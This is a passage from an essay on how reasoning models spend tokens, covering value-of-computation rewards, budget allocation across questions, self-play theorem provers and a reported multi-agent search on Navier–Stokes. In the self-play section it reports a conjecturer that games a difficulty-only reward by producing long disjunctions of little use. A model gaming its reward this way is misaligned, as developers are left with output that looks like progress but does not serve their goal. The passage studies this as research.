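*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but leaves the answer right, from harmful overthinking, which makes it wrong. The two kinds violate different norms. Verbose overthinking violates Pettigrew's cost inequality, because the tokens are worth more than what the extra reasoning gains. If overthinking is harmful on average for some type of question, the model's later answers are also less reliable than its earlier ones, so the value of information theorem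 gives no reason to wait for them.

### Putting a price on tokens

A reasoning model stops when its training has made stopping likely, so how developers reward it largely determines how long it reasons. It doesn't normally calculate whether its next sentence is worth writing.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based this reward on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question x with correct answer y, a piece of reasoning z earns

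log P(y given x and z) − log P(y given x) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

The probabilities are the model's own. If the reasoning raises its probability of giving the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the benefit is log 4, or about 1.39. If it raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.96, the benefit is only about 0.18. Long reasoning is therefore worthwhile mainly on questions that the model would probably get wrong without it.

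For each training question, the researchers sampled four pieces of reasoning, kept those that scored above the average and trained the model to produce more like them. They repeated this for five rounds. The table compares the results with an earlier method, STaR, which keeps any reasoning that leads to the correct answer. The figures are averages over tests of science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

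| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

With the new reward, the models used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than with STaR and were no less accurate. They also became better at adjusting the length of their reasoning to the question. The smaller model wrote about half as much on questions it could already answer directly as on the others.

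This training comes close to implementing Pettigrew's cost inequality. But the reward depends on the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when it decides whether to continue. The developers also choose γ, and if they doubled it, the model would learn to stop sooner even if it was just as unsure. The model acquires a habit that works well on average across the training questions, which makes it more like a bounded optimal program than an agent that estimates its own expected accuracy.

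Simple rewards for answer length can backfire. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3 models with a bonus for short answers. One model's answers first got shorter, then longer again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. When the researchers rewarded long answers instead, the models increasingly repeated themselves.

He and colleagues also found that length was related to accuracy mainly on questions that a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The value of computation predicts this, since more thinking can do little for a question that a model nearly always or almost never gets right, though many developers had assumed that the hardest questions deserve the most tokens. The finding is based on natural differences in length, so poor starts may explain part of it.

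In the CARE training method, whether longer answers are rewarded depends on the question. The model answers each question several times, and the program compares the accuracy of the shorter half of the answers with that of the longer half. Longer answers get a bonus if the longer half is more accurate and a penalty if the shorter half is. If the halves are equally accurate, length has no effect. CARE raised accuracy on one competition by up to 4 percentage points over ordinary training, and the model used up to 37 percent fewer tokens than it did before training.

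CARE rewards longer reasoning when the evidence shows any gain in accuracy, however small. It doesn't weigh that gain against the extra computation, so it doesn't implement the cost inequality. The bonus for length can be large, although He and colleagues describe length as a secondary part of the reward. A wrong answer of the maximum length can earn 1 point, nearly as much as a very short right answer.

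A system can also make the choice explicitly as it works. Under a fixed token budget, *BOSS* (2026) chooses whether to return its current answer, generate another or compare the ones it has. This is a small version of the decision process that Hay and colleagues described, with two kinds of computation and the option to stop.

### Several questions under one budget

A sensible student in an exam skips a hard question that is worth only two points. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models mathematics exams with a shared token budget. The models could see each question's point value and could answer in any order.

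The table shows how the models divided their effort. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none. The last column covers only the five models that the researchers ran themselves.

| Questions in the exam | Correlation of effort with later position | With difficulty | With points | Share of questions that got substantial work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 80% |
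| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 61% |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 40% |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran out of tokens before the end. How many points each question was worth made almost no difference. Two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when hard questions worth little came first than when easy questions worth more came first. In one set of ten-question exams, the models used about a third of their tokens on questions that they had also failed when allowed up to 40,960 tokens for each.

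An agent would behave this way if it applied Friedman's ZIP to whichever question came next. The behavior violates Pettigrew's norm of maximizing expected value. The hardest part of following that norm is deciding how much each question matters, but that can't explain the violation here, because the researchers printed the points for each question. When the researchers told the models to plan their time, the share of questions that got substantial work in the longest exams rose from 40 to 54 percent, but effort was still almost unrelated to points.

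In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from spring 2026. Each contest had six problems, and the budget was either 20 or 80 percent of what the model used when it had no limit. They also ran the model on each problem alone and used the results to work out, in hindsight, the best way to divide the same budget. The table shows the average number of mathematics problems solved with the 20 percent budget.

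| Model | Solved without tools | Best division without tools | Solved with tools | Best division with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 4.30 | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.54 | 3.70 | 4.64 | 5.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.34 | 3.94 | 4.48 | 5.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 3.64 | 4.96 |

Each budget depends on the model's usual consumption, so the rows are not a ranking of the models. Across mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles, the best division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons. No real reasoner could match the best division every time, because it relies on knowing which attempts succeeded. But the models' mistakes are visible even without that comparison. On the tighter budget without tools, the first problem took between 21 and 53 percent of the output, although the problems were in random order and an equal share would have been 17 percent.

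The models missed some problems that they would have solved if they had divided their budget in the best way. With tools and the tight budget, the most common reason was that the model had spent its budget on other problems, which accounted for 66 percent of these misses by GPT-5.5 and 59 percent by Claude Opus 4.8. With the looser budget, GPT-5.5 more often gave up on a problem after making some progress. The models therefore stopped too late on some problems and too early on others, so simply telling them to think more or less would not fix their use of the budget.

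Wang and colleagues had three of the models look briefly at every problem before returning to any of them. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average on programming from 2.60 to 4.10 problems, but lowered GLM-5.2's average on mathematics from 4.48 to 4.04. The researchers think this is because a failed test shows where a program needs more work, while a few minutes on a mathematics problem may reveal little about how long the rest will take.

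This may be partly because training usually rewards a model for one answer at a time. Using more tokens on one question then doesn't leave fewer for the others, so training doesn't teach the model how useful those tokens would be on another question.

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) had 20 models decide in advance which problems to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each. The plans did much worse when the researchers enforced the token limits than when the limits were only advisory, partly because the models budgeted badly even for problems they had solved before. The tokens a model used to write its plan didn't count against the budget, so the test doesn't account for the effort of deciding what to think about.

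Developers can instead have a separate program divide the token budget among questions. The one in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) gives no tokens to questions whose expected benefit is less than what the tokens would be worth on other questions. This applies the cost inequality to a whole batch of questions if the program's forecasts are good, but they often aren't. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a small network used a model's internal activity to forecast how much reasoning each question would need. Dividing tokens according to these forecasts worked better than an equal split when there were 16 to 96 tokens per question, but worse than one on larger budgets.

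### Provers that write their own conjectures

A self-play theorem prover generates many of its own questions, whereas people chose the questions in the exams. Its conjecturer proposes statements, and its solver tries to prove them in a proof-checking language such as Lean. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained the conjecturer on statements that the solver could barely prove. The system proved 28.5 percent of a large set of problems, compared with 13.1 percent for the best earlier method.

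In such a system, a conjecture is useful if proving it can help the solver prove something else, even though nobody may care whether the conjecture itself is true. Difficulty alone is a poor measure of this usefulness. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that when they rewarded a conjecturer only for difficulty, it eventually produced mostly long disjunctions. More than 80 percent of its conjectures had an "or" in the conclusion, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the theorems the researchers wanted to prove. The solver could prove many of these conjectures, but they did little to help it prove those theorems.

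The mathematician had the same problem with disjunctions, because an hour spent on them could increase her total accuracy more than an hour spent on her lemma. In both cases, the measure of value does not depend on what the answers are for.

Bailey and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The conjecturer has to write each conjecture as a step toward a particular unsolved theorem, and a copy of the original model, called the Guide, rates how relevant and how clearly stated it is. The score is

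(1 − share of attempts that succeed) × (Guide's rating).

A conjecture scores zero if the solver fails to prove it in every attempt or if it is among the easiest 30 percent. Otherwise, its score is the share of attempts that failed multiplied by its rating. For example, a useful lemma rated 0.8 that the solver proves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A messy disjunction rated 0.1 that the solver proves in only one of eight attempts scores about 0.09.

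With this score, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) solved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The Guide contributed only modestly. Bailey and colleagues project that the system would eventually solve 67.1 percent of the theorems with it and 65.5 percent without it, and such projections can easily be off by a percentage point. Aiming at particular theorems seems to matter more, since a version with neither the targets nor the Guide did no better than ordinary training without conjectures.

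This measures a question's worth by its fruitfulness, which works because the system starts with a list of theorems that matter. People supplied that list, and they also wrote the Guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they read the conjectures and noted their flaws. The conjecturer chooses each statement, but the developers set the objective that defines a good one.

Other researchers try to measure usefulness more directly. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model theorems as a network and propose rewarding a conjecturer for covering the network more evenly, to keep it from drifting into artificially complicated statements. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares how practice on a conjecture would change the solver with how practice on a proof of a target theorem would change it. The more closely the two changes agree, the higher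 the conjecture scores.

Conjectures meant to interest mathematicians need more than practice value. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), a reviewing agent rates each conjecture from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and the need for new methods. The agent can search the literature and run computations within a fixed budget. These ratings resemble Friedman's list of reasons to pursue a question, and neither settles how to weigh a fascinating conjecture that may be hopeless against a dull one that is easy to prove.

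### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, a much larger search settled the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) lets readers separate what people decided from what the agents did.

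| People at OpenAI | The agents |
|---|---|
| Chose the open Millennium Prize problems, a few other important ones and some easier ones | Exchanged 4.9 million messages within their groups |
| Assigned some groups to prove that solutions stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down | Read stored web pages and ran code |
| Moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a success on a related problem | Solved the related problem and then Navier–Stokes |
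| Told groups to try different approaches, and later shared the best ideas between them | Produced the ideas, which OpenAI's Codex program collected and condensed |

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then made the most important decision about allocation. They concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution to work from. The whole search took 88 hours, so at most about 38 hours remained after this decision.

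The Euler problem was a small test that also produced a useful method. Its 100 agents used about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents running for all 88 hours would have used 880,000. Choosing to run this test was a good example of metareasoning by value of computation, but people made that choice. OpenAI's account mentions no group of agents that gave up its assigned problem for a better one. Within a group, the agents worked much as ZIP requires, looking for the means to answer a question that someone else had chosen.

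Testimony also affected the choice, since OpenAI began the search after hearing a rumor that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It later learned that the rumor concerned Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had instead solved a different version of the Euler problem. Even an inaccurate rumor can make it reasonable to think a problem is within reach, which raises the expected value of working on it. The rumor also led to a dispute over credit. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released.

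The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison estimated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although the search used a different, internal model. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

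The prize for a solution is $1 million, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it. The prize alone would not have justified the search, even if success had been certain. The company describes the search as an evaluation of its new model, and a famous unsolved problem is far more useful for that purpose than an equally hard but obscure one.
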